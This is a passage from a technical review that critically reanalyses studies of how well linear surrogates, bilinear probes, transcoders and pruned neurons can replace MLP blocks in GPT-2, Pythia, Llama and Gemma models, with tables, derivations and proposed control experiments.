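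Balogh regressed $\delta$ on 13 features of 50,000 tokens, including word frequency, part of speech and position. These features explained 0.2% of the variance of $\delta$ at layer 1, 1.3% at layer 12 and 0.8% at layer 23.

The right measure of the effect of token identity is the share of the total variance of $\delta$ that lies between tokens, corrected for bias as above. These scores don't measure that effect, because the regression can't distinguish two tokens with the same frequency and part of speech, even if one always has a high $\delta$ and the other never does. Any predictor would also score low here, because $\delta$ depends on which word happens to come next and so varies even when the block receives the same input.

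#### The lists of difficult tokens

The test on new text covered 221 listed tokens at layer 12. Their average $\delta$ had almost no correlation with their averages on other Wikipedia articles (0.041) or on fiction (−0.062). Of the 149 tokens that appeared again in the Wikipedia articles, 47 still had an average above the 0.05-nat threshold and 40 had a negative average.

The minimum of ten occurrences per listed token is too low for a quantity as skewed as $\delta$. If all tokens behaved identically, with 5% of occurrences raising the loss by 0.6 nats and the rest lowering it by 0.01, the average increase would be about 0.02 nats, in line with Balogh's results. Just one of these large increases among ten occurrences would put a token on the list, and 40% of tokens with ten occurrences would have at least one by chance.

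Real differences between tokens could also produce correlations this low. Suppose that $\delta$ has a standard deviation of 0.3 within a token, and that the true averages of different tokens have a standard deviation of 0.03. With ten occurrences per token in each corpus, the expected correlation between the two sets of averages is

$$\frac{0.03^2}{0.03^2 + 0.3^2/10} \approx 0.09$$

Using only tokens with high averages in the first corpus would usually lower the correlation further. With 149 and 100 tokens, the standard errors of Balogh's correlations are about 0.08 and 0.10, so he can't distinguish 0.09 from zero. The same calculation with 1,000 occurrences per token gives a correlation of 0.91, so a test restricted to common tokens would be far more informative.

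Balogh doesn't say how many tokens not on the list exceed the threshold on new text, so it is unclear whether 47 out of 149 is more than chance. His examples of instability are also weaker than they look, because all three words stay above the 0.05 threshold on fiction. The average drops from 0.42 to 0.08 for "side", from 0.37 to 0.06 for "on" and from 0.37 to 0.15 for "since". He is right that the lists transfer poorly, but noisy averages are enough to explain that.

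#### The classifiers

Balogh also trained gates, simple classifiers that predict at each position whether the surrogate is good enough. He compared gates with access to different parts of the MLP's input. The scores below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a gate ranks a position suited to the surrogate above one that needs the MLP block, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Layer | Full input | Token embedding only | Context only | "Token type" |
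|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.533 | 0.538 | 0.545 |
| 12 | 0.579 | 0.568 | 0.575 | 0.579 |
| 23 | 0.609 | 0.567 | 0.605 | 0.607 |

Balogh concludes from these numbers that context alone is sufficient and that token identity adds nothing. But the embedding alone achieves 86% of the full gate's advantage over guessing at layer 12, and 61% at layer 23. The "token type" gate does about as well as the full one at every layer. Balogh never defines that column, but if it means what its name suggests, the table contradicts his conclusion.

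The "context only" input also contains information about the token. Balogh computes it by subtracting the token's embedding from the MLP's input, but the remainder includes the outputs of earlier MLP blocks, which also depend on the token. The subtraction can also add information about the token, because it leaves a negative copy of the embedding wherever the input no longer contains the original.

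Balogh reports a cosine of about −0.35 between the embedding and the context component, and interprets it as context overwriting the token's identity. The embedding has a length of about 3.1, and the context component grows from 6.3 at layer 1 to 9.7 at layer 23. If the MLP's input were unrelated to the embedding, subtracting the embedding would by itself give a cosine of $-3.1/6.3 = -0.49$ at layer 1 and $-3.1/9.7 = -0.32$ at layer 23. The reported value is within that range, so it isn't evidence of overwriting.

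Balogh's broader claim, that MLP nonlinearity serves "context-dependent computation, not token-dependent computation", can't hold for every block. The MLP in Pythia's first layer receives no context, so its nonlinear computation depends only on the token. The surrogate's error there is therefore a fixed vector for each token, although the resulting change in loss still varies with the surrounding text. A researcher could test how far this token dependence extends to later blocks by applying the variance decomposition to the unexplained part of the output, which, unlike the loss, doesn't depend on which word comes next.

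## Comparison with nonlinear replacements

A linear surrogate with an $R^2$ of 0.40 misses 60% of the variance of the block's output, but the score doesn't show how much of that 60% another model could predict from the same data. To find out, a researcher can train a student network with the same form and size as the block, starting from random weights, to imitate the block. A student with the block's own weights would be perfect, so anything the trained student misses comes from too little text or incomplete training. The difference between the student's score and the linear surrogate's score is the demonstrated gain from nonlinearity.

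### How much a student can recover

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each of its MLP blocks has 8,192 hidden units, but only the eight most active contribute to the output at any token. A student of the same form, trained to imitate the middle block, had a normalised squared error of 0.01, roughly an $R^2$ of 0.99. An ordinary ReLU-style student with 1,024 units, all free to be active, had an error of 0.078.

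In that small model, data and training are therefore hardly a limit. But the block's output vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.709 with their closest matches among the student's, so a replacement can imitate a block almost perfectly without having the same internal parts.

*Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) compares a GELU network directly with the best linear map, fitted by ridge regression on 500,000 samples. The relative error was 4% to 6% for the network and 11% to 14% for the linear map. The targets were synthetic functions rather than trained blocks, and they included a skip connection, which inflates both scores in the way described earlier for the residual stream. Comparing the two errors with each other avoids the inflation, because the total variance cancels:

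$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{R^2_{\text{new}} - R^2_{\text{lin}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{lin}}} = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the new model}}{\text{squared error of the linear map}}$$

If the reported percentages are ratios of vector lengths, the GELU network recovers between 70% and 92% of what the linear map misses.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison between linear and nonlinear replacements needs some care, because nonlinear models have more parameters and no closed-form solution:

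1. Fit all replacements on the same documents, with enough text for the largest one.
2. State how many parameters each replacement has, including any linear path.
3. Build the nonlinear replacement as $Wx + b + P\,h(x)$, with $W$ and $b$ from least squares and $P$ starting at zero. Its score then starts at the linear score, and only the nonlinear part $h$ can raise it.
4. Train until the error on validation documents stops falling.
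5. Train a full-size student on the same text.

Enough text is the hardest of these to provide. In his detailed runs, Whipp had about 24,000 fitting tokens per block. Each token has 768 outputs, which gives 18 million numbers to fit, or only about four for each of the 4.7 million parameters in a full-size GPT-2 student. Whipp didn't train a student that large. His largest replacement has about a quarter of the parameters of GPT-2's block, so his results can't distinguish what is hard to imitate from what would need a larger network or more text.

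### Whipp's bilinear probe and GELU network

Whipp froze $W$ and $b$ at the least-squares solution and trained a small added term, the bilinear probe:

$$q(x) = P\big((Ax) \odot (Bx)\big)$$

$A$ and $B$ each project the input onto 16 directions, and $P$ turns the 16 resulting products into an output vector. (His parameter counts imply this form. The probe adds 37,632 parameters, which is three matrices of 12,288 entries and a vector of 768.)

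Across the 36 blocks of GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m, the median gain in $R^2$ was below 0.01, and the largest was 0.126, at block 2 of Pythia-160m. The gain was uncorrelated with the share of variance that the linear map left unexplained ($r = 0.004$). In llama-160m, for example, the probe added 0.004 at block 4, where the linear map left 61% of the variance unexplained, and 0.078 at block 1, where it left 53% unexplained.

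Whipp writes that the gain can't be negative because he stopped training at the best held-out score. This is guaranteed only if he chose the stopping point on the same tokens he used for scoring. Doing so would bias the gains slightly upward, so it can't explain why they are so small.

His second comparison is with a two-layer network that has 768 GELU units, a quarter as many hidden units as the original blocks. The following scores come from the larger runs, in which he trained the linear part together with the products:

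| Block | Linear map | Linear map plus 16 products | GELU network | Recovered by the products | Recovered by the GELU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1 | 0.954 | 0.956 | 0.960 | 4% | 13% |
| GPT-2, 10 | 0.736 | 0.746 | 0.768 | 4% | 12% |
| llama-160m, 1 | 0.402 | 0.475 | 0.483 | 12% | 14% |
| llama-160m, 10 | 0.527 | 0.539 | 0.585 | 3% | 12% |

The GELU network recovers nearly the same share of what the linear fit leaves unexplained in all four blocks, even though the linear scores range from 0.40 to 0.95. That share is probably an underestimate, because the network has no separate linear path and its 768 units must reproduce both the linear and nonlinear parts of the block. At block 1 of llama-160m, 16 products use about half as many parameters as the GELU network and do almost as well.

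Whipp also added 16 products to each of the GELU network's two layers. This raised $R^2$ by at most 0.003, and he concludes that the extra hidden layer helps but multiplication doesn't. However, the test adds only a few products to a network that already has 768 nonlinear units, so it is weak evidence about a network built mainly from products.

### Pairwise products that the probe would miss

Whipp interprets the small gains as a sign that the unexplained part is "higher-order or distributed structure". Higher-order structure would involve products of three or more inputs, but distributed structure could consist entirely of many pairwise products. He later treats the result as showing that products of two inputs can't recover the unexplained part, and proposes products of three or more as the next test. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion because, as he acknowledges, a higher rank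 might recover more.

The main problem is the number of output directions. Whatever the 16 products are, $P$ combines only 16 columns, so the probe can change the output along at most 16 directions. If the variance of the unexplained part were spread evenly over all 768 directions, even a perfect prediction along 16 of them would recover only

$$\frac{16}{768} \approx 2.1\%$$

For block 4 of llama-160m, this would limit the gain to 0.013, and the measured gain is 0.004. The variance in real blocks is probably spread less evenly, which would raise the limit, but Whipp doesn't report its distribution.

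The probe can fail badly even on a block that consists only of pairwise products. For example, a block could take 768 independent standard normal inputs, multiply the first by the second, the third by the fourth and so on, and write each of the 384 products to its own output coordinate. The best linear map scores 0, and a probe with 16 products can recover at most 16 of the 384, or 4.2%.

The limit also helps explain the missing correlation. The probe does best where the unexplained part is concentrated in a few output directions, and this concentration need not depend on the part's size. At Pythia's block 2, the probe recovers about 37% of the unexplained part, so at least that much of its variance must lie along 16 directions. Massive activations are a possible cause, because a single product can reproduce the squaring that creates them in Llama 2 7B. Refitting the probe without the first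 position of each sequence would test this for Pythia.

In several early blocks, a few pairwise products capture information that affects the model's predictions, even when they can barely raise $R^2$. At block 3 of llama-160m, the linear map already has an $R^2$ of 0.98, so the products can add at most about 0.02. Replacing the MLP with the linear map alone raises perplexity by 40 points (0.68 nats), but adding the products reduces that increase to 12 points (0.26 nats). At Pythia's blocks 1 and 2, the products cut the increase roughly in half, from 63 to 33 points and from 56 to 27. They have almost no benefit from block 4 onwards in all three models.

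A better test would gradually increase the number of products from 16 to 3,072 and compare each model with a GELU network that has as many hidden units and the same frozen linear path. If the product models' performance levelled off well below that of the GELU networks and the full-size student, that would be evidence of higher-order structure.

### Models trained with bilinear MLPs

Some language models have MLP blocks that compute only pairwise products. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained models with such blocks:

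$$y = P\big((Wx) \odot (Vx)\big)$$

Here $W$ and $V$ are the block's two input projections and $P$ is its output matrix. They compared this design with two ordinary gated blocks in a six-layer model of about 30 million parameters, trained on children's stories:

| | Bilinear | ReLU gate | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after equal passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Loss after equal training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

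SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes through the data to reach the bilinear model's loss, but the difference vanished when training time was equal. The language models had no biases in these blocks. Adding biases $b$ and $c$ to the two projections would produce a linear term, because

$$(Wx + b) \odot (Vx + c) = Wx \odot Vx + c \odot Wx + b \odot Vx + b \odot c$$

Without biases, each block is purely quadratic, although a linear surrogate can still fit part of it if the projections have non-zero averages.

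These models show why a small probe can fail on a quadratic block. For any output direction $u$, the block's output along $u$ is

$$u \cdot y = x^\top Q_u\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2$$

where $Q_u$ is a symmetric matrix computed from the weights, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $v_i$. Pearce and colleagues took output directions from sparse autoencoders and kept only the two most important eigenvectors for each. For most features, this approximation had a correlation above 0.75 with the feature's actual activation on tokens where the feature was active. One feature, active after words such as "not", boosts positive words when the context is negative. Its two main eigenvectors compute something close to a logical AND of negation and negative sentiment.

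Each output feature can therefore depend mainly on a few squared projections, but these projections differ between features, so a block that writes thousands of features may need thousands of products in total. Running Whipp's probe on one of these bilinear models would show how much it detects in a block known to be quadratic. If it gained less than 0.01 there too, its failure on GPT-2 would be almost no evidence about higher-order structure.

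#### Converting a trained model

A model that learns well with bilinear blocks doesn't show that an ordinary trained block is close to bilinear. The other layers can adapt to the restriction during training, and stacking several quadratic blocks still produces products of many inputs.

Pearce and colleagues also tried to convert an existing model, TinyLlama, to bilinear form. Its gate uses the function $z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta z)$ with $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0$ the function becomes $z/2$, so the block is bilinear. They lowered $\beta$ to zero over 120 million tokens of fine-tuning and continued fine-tuning for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy fine-tuned on the same text with $\beta$ unchanged.

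This is a small increase, given that the gate function changed throughout the model and the further training used only a tiny fraction of the original 3 trillion tokens. But the weights also changed, so the result shows that a little further training can turn TinyLlama into a good bilinear model, not that its original blocks were nearly bilinear. Testing that would require fitting a wide bilinear layer to the inputs and outputs of a frozen block. The closest result is Belrose and Rigg's quadratic fit to a digit classifier, but no one has yet done the same for a language model's MLP block.

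### Transcoders and the linear path

A transcoder is a wide network trained to predict a block's output from its input, with only a few hidden units active at each token. It is used for interpretation because a unit that is rarely active may represent one recognisable concept. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs its own input, a transcoder models what the block computes. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder on the MLP's input. Of these, 6 transcoder features and 16 autoencoder features appeared to respond to a single token regardless of context.

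Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear path to the transcoder:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ start at zero and $b_2$ starts at the block's average output, so training begins from mean ablation.

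The linear path helps because a sparse network can't easily approximate a linear map that uses many directions. With $k = 32$, the sparse part responds to small input changes along at most 32 directions at any one token, out of 768 in Pythia-160m. $W_{\text{skip}}$ can respond along all 768, so the sparse units can model what a fixed matrix can't.

Running the replacements inside the model increased its loss substantially, and the table gives the percentage increase for each. The detection score measures how often another language model, given a written explanation of a feature, correctly predicts whether the feature is active in a piece of text. Guessing would score 50%.

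| Model | $k$ | Loss increase: autoencoder | Transcoder | Skip transcoder | Detection: autoencoder | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Pythia-160m | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 32 | 0.49% | | 0.43% | 72.7% | | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50% | | 1.00% | 71.7% | | 79.4% |
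| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60% | | 0.53% | 75.8% | | 79.6% |

In Pythia-160m with $k = 32$, the skip connection cuts the loss increase by 41%. It adds about 590,000 parameters to a transcoder that has about 50 million, ten times as many as the block itself. The 60% cut at $k = 64$ is less reliable because the plain transcoder does worse there than at $k = 32$ despite having more active units, which suggests that its training went less well. Paulo and colleagues also report that the skip connection lowers the reconstruction error.

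They conclude that the improvement doesn't reduce interpretability. The scores support this for the sparse features, but they don't cover $W_{\text{skip}}$, a dense matrix with no explanation attached. If the linear path takes over part of the block's computation from the features, the scores no longer assess that part.

#### The linear path is not the surrogate

It would be a mistake to read $W_{\text{skip}}$ as the best linear approximation to the block. Let $z$ be the vector of sparse activations and $W$ the surrogate's matrix. For a given sparse part, least squares makes the best linear path

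$$W_{\text{skip}} = W - W_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(z, x)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x)^{-1}$$

The sparse units are usually correlated with the input, so they supply some of the linear part, and $W_{\text{skip}}$ supplies the rest. A trained skip transcoder with its sparse units deleted would therefore score worse than a linear map fitted on its own.

Paulo and colleagues don't report a score for the linear map alone, and they leave a comparison with an affine approximation of the block to future work. Without that score, it is unclear how much of a skip transcoder's performance comes from its tens of thousands of features. Balogh's results allow only a rough estimate. The smallest loss increase he measured with the linear surrogate in Pythia-160M was 0.083 nats. If the model's loss were 3 nats, the skip transcoder's 0.73% increase would be about 0.022 nats, and the sparse features would remove roughly three quarters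 of the loss increase caused by the linear surrogate. However, the two studies used different text and possibly different layers, and Balogh fitted on 10,000 tokens while Paulo and colleagues trained on 8 billion.

### Pruned neurons as an alternative

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asked whether keeping only the most active of a block's original hidden units works as well as learning new ones with a transcoder. At each token, they kept between 32 and 128 hidden activations of a gated MLP and set the others to zero.

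Without any correction this worked badly. In Gemma 3 4B the error exceeded the variance of the output, so the pruned block did worse than a constant. They then trained a $d \times d$ matrix and a bias to correct the pruned output $y_k$, and in another version added a linear path from the input:

$$\hat y = W_{\text{recon}}\,y_k + b \qquad\qquad \hat y = W_{\text{recon}}\,y_k + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b$$

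With the first correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original's, measured by KL divergence, than with a transcoder. The squared error at the block's output was still higher than the transcoder's. Adding the linear path reduced the squared error but did not improve the KL divergence. (The paper is inconsistent about the remaining difference. Its main text says that such additions close some of the gap in squared error, while its appendix places the transcoders between the two versions above, which would mean that the linear path closes all of it.)

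The comparison favours the pruned neurons because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the corrections to reduce both the squared error and the KL divergence, while the training they describe for their own transcoders has no KL term. A transcoder with the same correction and objective might match them. The different objectives could also explain why the linear path lowered the loss for Paulo and colleagues but did not lower the KL divergence here, where $W_{\text{recon}}$ had already been trained to correct the model's predictions.

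Both versions contain the pruned neurons, so neither is a linear map alone. Training a linear surrogate with the same combined objective would show how much of the repair is possible without neurons.

#### Neurons inside transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. They counted a feature as a copy if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with those of the same neuron. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, these copies made up 5.9% of a transcoder's features but 57.9% of all feature activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the shares were 37.1% and 82.8%.

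The copies also account for most of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the block's. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the average cosine between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. The copies alone gave about the same value, and the other features alone gave about 0.05. One could run the same test on a linear surrogate, whose Jacobian is $W$ at every token. If the average cosine for $W$ were close to 0.3, the transcoder's sparse features would have little advantage in describing how the block responds to small changes in its input.

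Averaged over 113 classification tasks, the best single neuron predicted the label better than the best single transcoder feature in all eight models, by 0.011 to 0.071 AUC. Transcoders were better at detecting specific word pairs such as "social security". In Gemma 3 4B, the text that most strongly activated the selected transcoder feature contained the right pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with 0% for neurons. These features may be useful labels of what is in the text, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents them. A table indexed by the previous and current token would be a natural baseline for these features.

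## Replacing several blocks, routing by position and retraining

Tests on single blocks don't predict what happens when surrogates replace many blocks at once, because the damage grows faster than the number of blocks. Balogh tried two ways of limiting the damage in GPT-2 Medium, using the surrogate only at some token positions and fine-tuning the rest of the model after the replacement.

### Why single-block costs do not add up

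The table adds up the costs of Balogh's single replacements, 0.016 to 0.025 nats each in these layers, and compares the sums with the increases he measured after replacing several blocks together, before any fine-tuning:

| Blocks replaced | Sum of single costs, in nats | Measured perplexity increase | In nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (layers 10 to 13) | 0.06 to 0.10 | 17.9% | 0.16 |
| 12 (layers 4 to 15) | 0.19 to 0.30 | 246% | 1.24 |

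The comparison is approximate, because the joint tests used different splits of the text and different sequence lengths.

One reason for the excess is that each surrogate is the best linear fit for inputs from the original model, but after an earlier block is replaced, it receives inputs that contain the earlier surrogate's errors. *SHIFT-LLM Distribution Shift Correction in Depth-Pruned LLMs* (Bahri, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for deleted layers, where the next layer receives a stream unlike any in its training and the shift can spread through the rest of the network.

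The errors can also reinforce each other. For small errors, the damage to the predictions is roughly quadratic in the total error, so it includes a term for every pair of surrogates. If $k$ errors would each cost $c$ alone and every pair has correlation $\rho$ in its effect on the predictions, the total is

$$c\,\big(k + k(k-1)\rho\big)$$

The measured increases imply a $\rho$ of 0.2 to 0.5 for four blocks and 0.3 to 0.5 for twelve. A moderate correlation could therefore explain both results even if the changed inputs did no harm. (An increase of 1.24 nats is too large for the quadratic approximation to be accurate, so this is only a rough check.)

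Refitting in sequence removes the mismatch in inputs:

1. Fit a surrogate for the earliest chosen block and install it.
2. Run the modified model on the fitting text and record the inputs that now reach the next chosen block.
3. Fit that block's surrogate on the new inputs, install it, and continue towards the output.

In step 3, the surrogate can be fitted to the block's output on its new input or to the block's output at the same token in the original model. With the first target, the fit still measures how linear the block is. The second may give a better model, because the surrogate can correct some of the errors from earlier replacements, but its score then depends on both the block's linearity and how well the surrogate corrects those errors.

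In *From Layers to Submodules*, Cunegatti, Vukojevic and colleagues (2026) do part of this by replacing attention blocks first, then using activations from the partly compressed model to choose which MLP blocks to replace. Balogh doesn't report a sequential fit without fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the 246% one would have prevented.

### Routing by position

Balogh's gate is a logistic classifier that takes the block's normalised input at each position. It sends the position to the surrogate if its output exceeds 0.5, and to the original block otherwise. In GPT-2 Medium it has 1,025 parameters, one weight for each input coordinate plus a bias.

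The training labels come from $\delta$, the rise in loss that the surrogate causes at a position. He labelled positions at or below the median $\delta$ as suitable for the surrogate and the rest as needing the block. If the surrogate lowered the loss at fewer than 5% of positions, he used the 25th percentile instead. He reports 25,000 to 50,000 training positions, but the text he set aside for training has only 20,000 tokens, so some of the positions may have come from the evaluation text.

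The gates separated the two classes poorly, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.61 in GPT-2 Medium. Dividing the inputs into 20 clusters and using each cluster's average $\delta$ as the prediction worked about as well. Yet the gates sent 25% to 56% of positions to the surrogate while raising perplexity by less than 1%.

#### Why a weak classifier is enough

Balogh explains this by the skew in $\delta$. At most positions the surrogate hardly changes the loss, so a gate only has to avoid using it at the few positions where it raises the loss substantially. Suppose 5% of positions account for the whole increase in loss. A gate that uses the surrogate at 40% of all positions, but at only a fifth of that 5%, halves the increase compared with choosing 40% of positions at random. Its AUC could still be barely above 0.5, because that 5% is only a tenth of the positions labelled as needing the block.

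But random choice would also look good by the 1% standard. For a block that costs 1.6% to 2.5% when the surrogate runs everywhere, using it at a random 40% of positions should cost about 0.6% to 1.0%. Balogh doesn't report a random baseline. The following table estimates one for the first layer by multiplying the full cost in nats by the share of positions routed to the surrogate:

| Model, layer 0 | Surrogate everywhere | Share routed | Random routing (estimate) | Best gate |
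|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | +1.8% | 53.5% | +0.9% | +0.43% |
| Pythia-160M | +16.9% | 18.0% | +2.9% | +1.57% |
| Pythia-410M | +9.5% | 34.9% | +3.2% | +1.29% |
| Pythia-1B | +27.1% | 8.2% | +2.0% | +0.13% |

The gates beat the estimated random baseline in all four models, so they contain some useful information. In Pythia's first layer, where the MLP receives no context, that information can only be about the current token. Routing by token can therefore sometimes help, although Balogh calls it a dead end.

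The share of positions routed to the surrogate is a poor measure of how linear a block is, because the median split labels half of the positions as suitable whether the surrogate is good or bad. The average share is similar in GPT-2 Medium (39.9%) and Pythia-160M (42.4%), although the surrogates do much more damage in Pythia-160M.

#### Gates that improve the model

In 4 of 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium and 11 of 36 in GPT-2 Large, the best gate gave lower perplexity than the original model. Balogh takes this as a sign that the MLP blocks overfit at some positions. The improvements are very small, at most 0.10% in GPT-2 Medium and 0.25% in GPT-2 Large. The 0.10% improvement is within the sampling noise of a 12,000-token test, and picking the best of four gate designs for each layer makes small improvements more likely to appear by chance. The gates were also trained on losses from Wikipedia text,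 so a real improvement might reflect adaptation to that text.

Balogh estimates that gates in all 23 layers would save about 35% of the MLP computation and 21% of the whole forward pass, counted in arithmetic operations rather than measured running time. He doesn't give the perplexity with all the gates switched on. Each gate alone raises perplexity by less than 1%, but replacing twelve blocks at once raises it far more than the single-block tests suggest, so the increase can't be assumed to stay that small with every gate on.

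### Progressive replacement

Balogh next replaced blocks permanently, starting in the middle of GPT-2 Medium and working outwards. After each of the twelve replacements, he fine-tuned the rest of the model for 50 steps, and he added another 200 steps at the end. The surrogates stayed fixed throughout. All 800 steps used the same text of only about 20,000 tokens, so the model saw it many times.

| Blocks replaced | Latest layer replaced | Perplexity after fine-tuning | Change from the original |
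|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 27.17 | |
| 1 | 12 | 24.79 | −8.8% |
| 2 | 11 | 24.65 | −9.3% |
| 3 | 13 | 25.13 | −7.5% |
| 4 | 10 | 25.97 | −4.4% |
| 5 | 14 | 27.17 | 0.0% |
| 6 | 9 | 28.47 | +4.8% |
| 7 | 15 | 30.81 | +13.4% |
| 8 | 8 | 32.78 | +20.6% |
| 12 | 7, 6, 5, 4 | 46.71 | +71.9% |

Five blocks can therefore be replaced with no net loss in performance, but only because the table compares a fine-tuned model with an original that was not fine-tuned. The gain from fine-tuning happens to offset the damage from replacing five blocks. A fair comparison would give the original model the same fine-tuning steps at every stage.

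The later rows show that the effect of replacing a block depends on which others have already been replaced. Replacing layer 8 alone raised perplexity by 1.6%, the smallest increase for any single layer. When layer 8 was the eighth block replaced, perplexity rose by 6.4% over the previous stage, even after 50 more steps of fine-tuning.

The gradual schedule didn't improve the final result. Replacing all twelve blocks at once and fine-tuning for 300 steps also ended at about +72%.

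### Were the replaced blocks harmful?

In a longer experiment, Balogh replaced only the blocks in layers 10 to 13 and fine-tuned on 117.9 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Replacing the blocks raised perplexity from 22.98 to 27.09, and 2,000 steps of fine-tuning lowered it to 20.64, 10.2% below the original. He concludes that the nonlinear blocks in these layers were "actively harmful".

His own control contradicts this. If the blocks were harmful, a model without them should end up better than one that keeps them and has the same fine-tuning. Instead, ordinary fine-tuning with all blocks in place did better:

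| Model | Change in perplexity from the original |
|---|---|
| Four linear blocks, 2,000 steps | −10.2% |
| Four linear blocks, continued training | −13.5% |
| Original blocks, ordinary fine-tuning | −14.8% |
| Gated mixture of linear and original blocks | −17.3% |

The unmodified architecture outperforms the linear versions by 0.015 to 0.053 nats. The gap is small, which suggests the rest of the model can largely compensate for four linear blocks, at least on Wikipedia text.

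The case for harm therefore depends on the gated model. This model starts from the linear version after 2,000 training steps, and only its gates, which have 262,000 parameters in total, are trained for another 3,000. The gates mix the outputs of the surrogate and the original block instead of selecting one, and the original block gets an average weight of 0.356.

The gated model thus reached its better score after its nonlinear blocks were partly restored, which is more naturally read as evidence that those blocks help. Its four surrogates also give it about 4.2 million parameters that the control lacks. A soft mixture has to compute both paths, so it saves no computation.

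The training budgets may be unequal too. The gated model had 5,000 steps in total, while Balogh says only that the control had the "same compute budget". If that meant 2,000 steps, more training might have let the control catch up, since perplexity in the linear version was still falling at that point. A convincing test would fine-tune the original model for 5,000 steps, with and without an added linear path and gates.

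#### Results on fiction

The replacements did more damage on the fiction passages of LAMBADA:

| Stage | Wikipedia | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| After replacement, before fine-tuning | +17.9% | +36.7% |
| After 200 steps | −1.0% | +23.7% |
| After 800 steps | −4.8% | +43.3% |
| After 2,000 steps | −10.2% | +38.6% |

Balogh attributes the LAMBADA result to fine-tuning on Wikipedia rather than to the linear replacement, but perplexity was already 36.7% higher before any fine-tuning, and the remaining steps changed this by only two points overall. The gated model still did 19.7% worse than the original on LAMBADA. He doesn't give a LAMBADA score for the ordinary fine-tuned model, which would show how much of that loss comes from specialising in Wikipedia.

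The first row is also the best available evidence on whether a fitted matrix transfers to other text. Surrogates fitted on Wikipedia raised the loss by 0.31 nats on fiction, compared with 0.16 on Wikipedia. The larger increase could mean that the surrogates transfer poorly or that fiction depends more on these four blocks. Distinguishing between these explanations would require refitting the surrogates on fiction.

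### Whipp's control with the original block

Whipp avoids much of this confusion by giving the original block the same fine-tuning as its replacements. He trains one block at a time for 200 steps on WikiText-2 and keeps the rest of the model fixed. The table gives the change in perplexity from the untouched model, in points:

| Block | Linear surrogate, before | Linear surrogate, after | GELU network, after | Original block, after |
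|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1 | +0.77 | −6.92 | −17.25 | −20.70 |
| GPT-2, 10 | +4.70 | +2.02 | −14.36 | −20.39 |
| llama-160m, 1 | +16.21 | −5.64 | −6.16 | −16.01 |

Replacing GPT-2's block 1 with a linear surrogate and training it improves the model by almost 7 points, but giving the original block the same training improves it three times as much (last column). No replacement beats the original block in any of the three cases. Balogh's early gains are also less surprising given that 200 training steps on a single block cut GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia by a third.

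For block 1 of GPT-2, training widened the gap between surrogate and original from 0.012 to 0.275 nats. The fitted surrogate reproduced most of what the block contributed at the start, but it learned much less than the original during training. Whipp attributes the gap to the wide block's extra capacity. Too little training may add to it, because gradient descent converges very slowly for a linear layer at this block, and this run had only 200 steps. The gap after fine-tuning therefore doesn't measure how nonlinear the original block was.

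Whipp says the gains come from adapting to Wikipedia, and that none of his models had seen it in training. OpenAI did remove Wikipedia pages from GPT-2's training text, but Pythia was trained on the Pile, which includes English Wikipedia, and the model card for llama-160m also lists Wikipedia as training data. The 16-point gain for llama-160m must therefore have another source, possibly WikiText's unusual formatting, which puts spaces before punctuation marks. Whipp's mistake doesn't weaken the control, because the surrogate and the original block were trained on the same text.

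### Linear replacement in larger models

Compression researchers have tried closed-form linear maps in much larger models, up to 70 billion parameters. Most of their results are only weak evidence about MLP blocks, because the maps replace attention blocks or whole layers. The table gives average accuracy on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests. The studies use different tests, and the layers chosen for deletion and for replacement may also differ.

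| Study | Parts replaced | Model | Original | Linear maps | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdogan and colleagues | Attention in 8 of 32 layers | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2 | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| Erdogan and colleagues | 8 of 32 whole layers | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2 | 59.3 | 40.2 |
| Erdogan and colleagues | Attention in 32 of 80 layers | Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.7 |
| Bahri and colleagues | 8 of 32 whole layers | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 71.0 | 61.6 | 57.2 |
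| Cunegatti and colleagues | Attention in 8 layers, MLP in 8 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 64.2 | 57.0 | |

Deleting attention blocks preserves almost as much accuracy as replacing the same number of them, so the high accuracy after replacement shows mainly that the model can do without those blocks. Replacing whole layers lowers accuracy by about ten points, but some of that loss may come from removing the attention output rather than the MLP's nonlinearity.

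#### Whole layers

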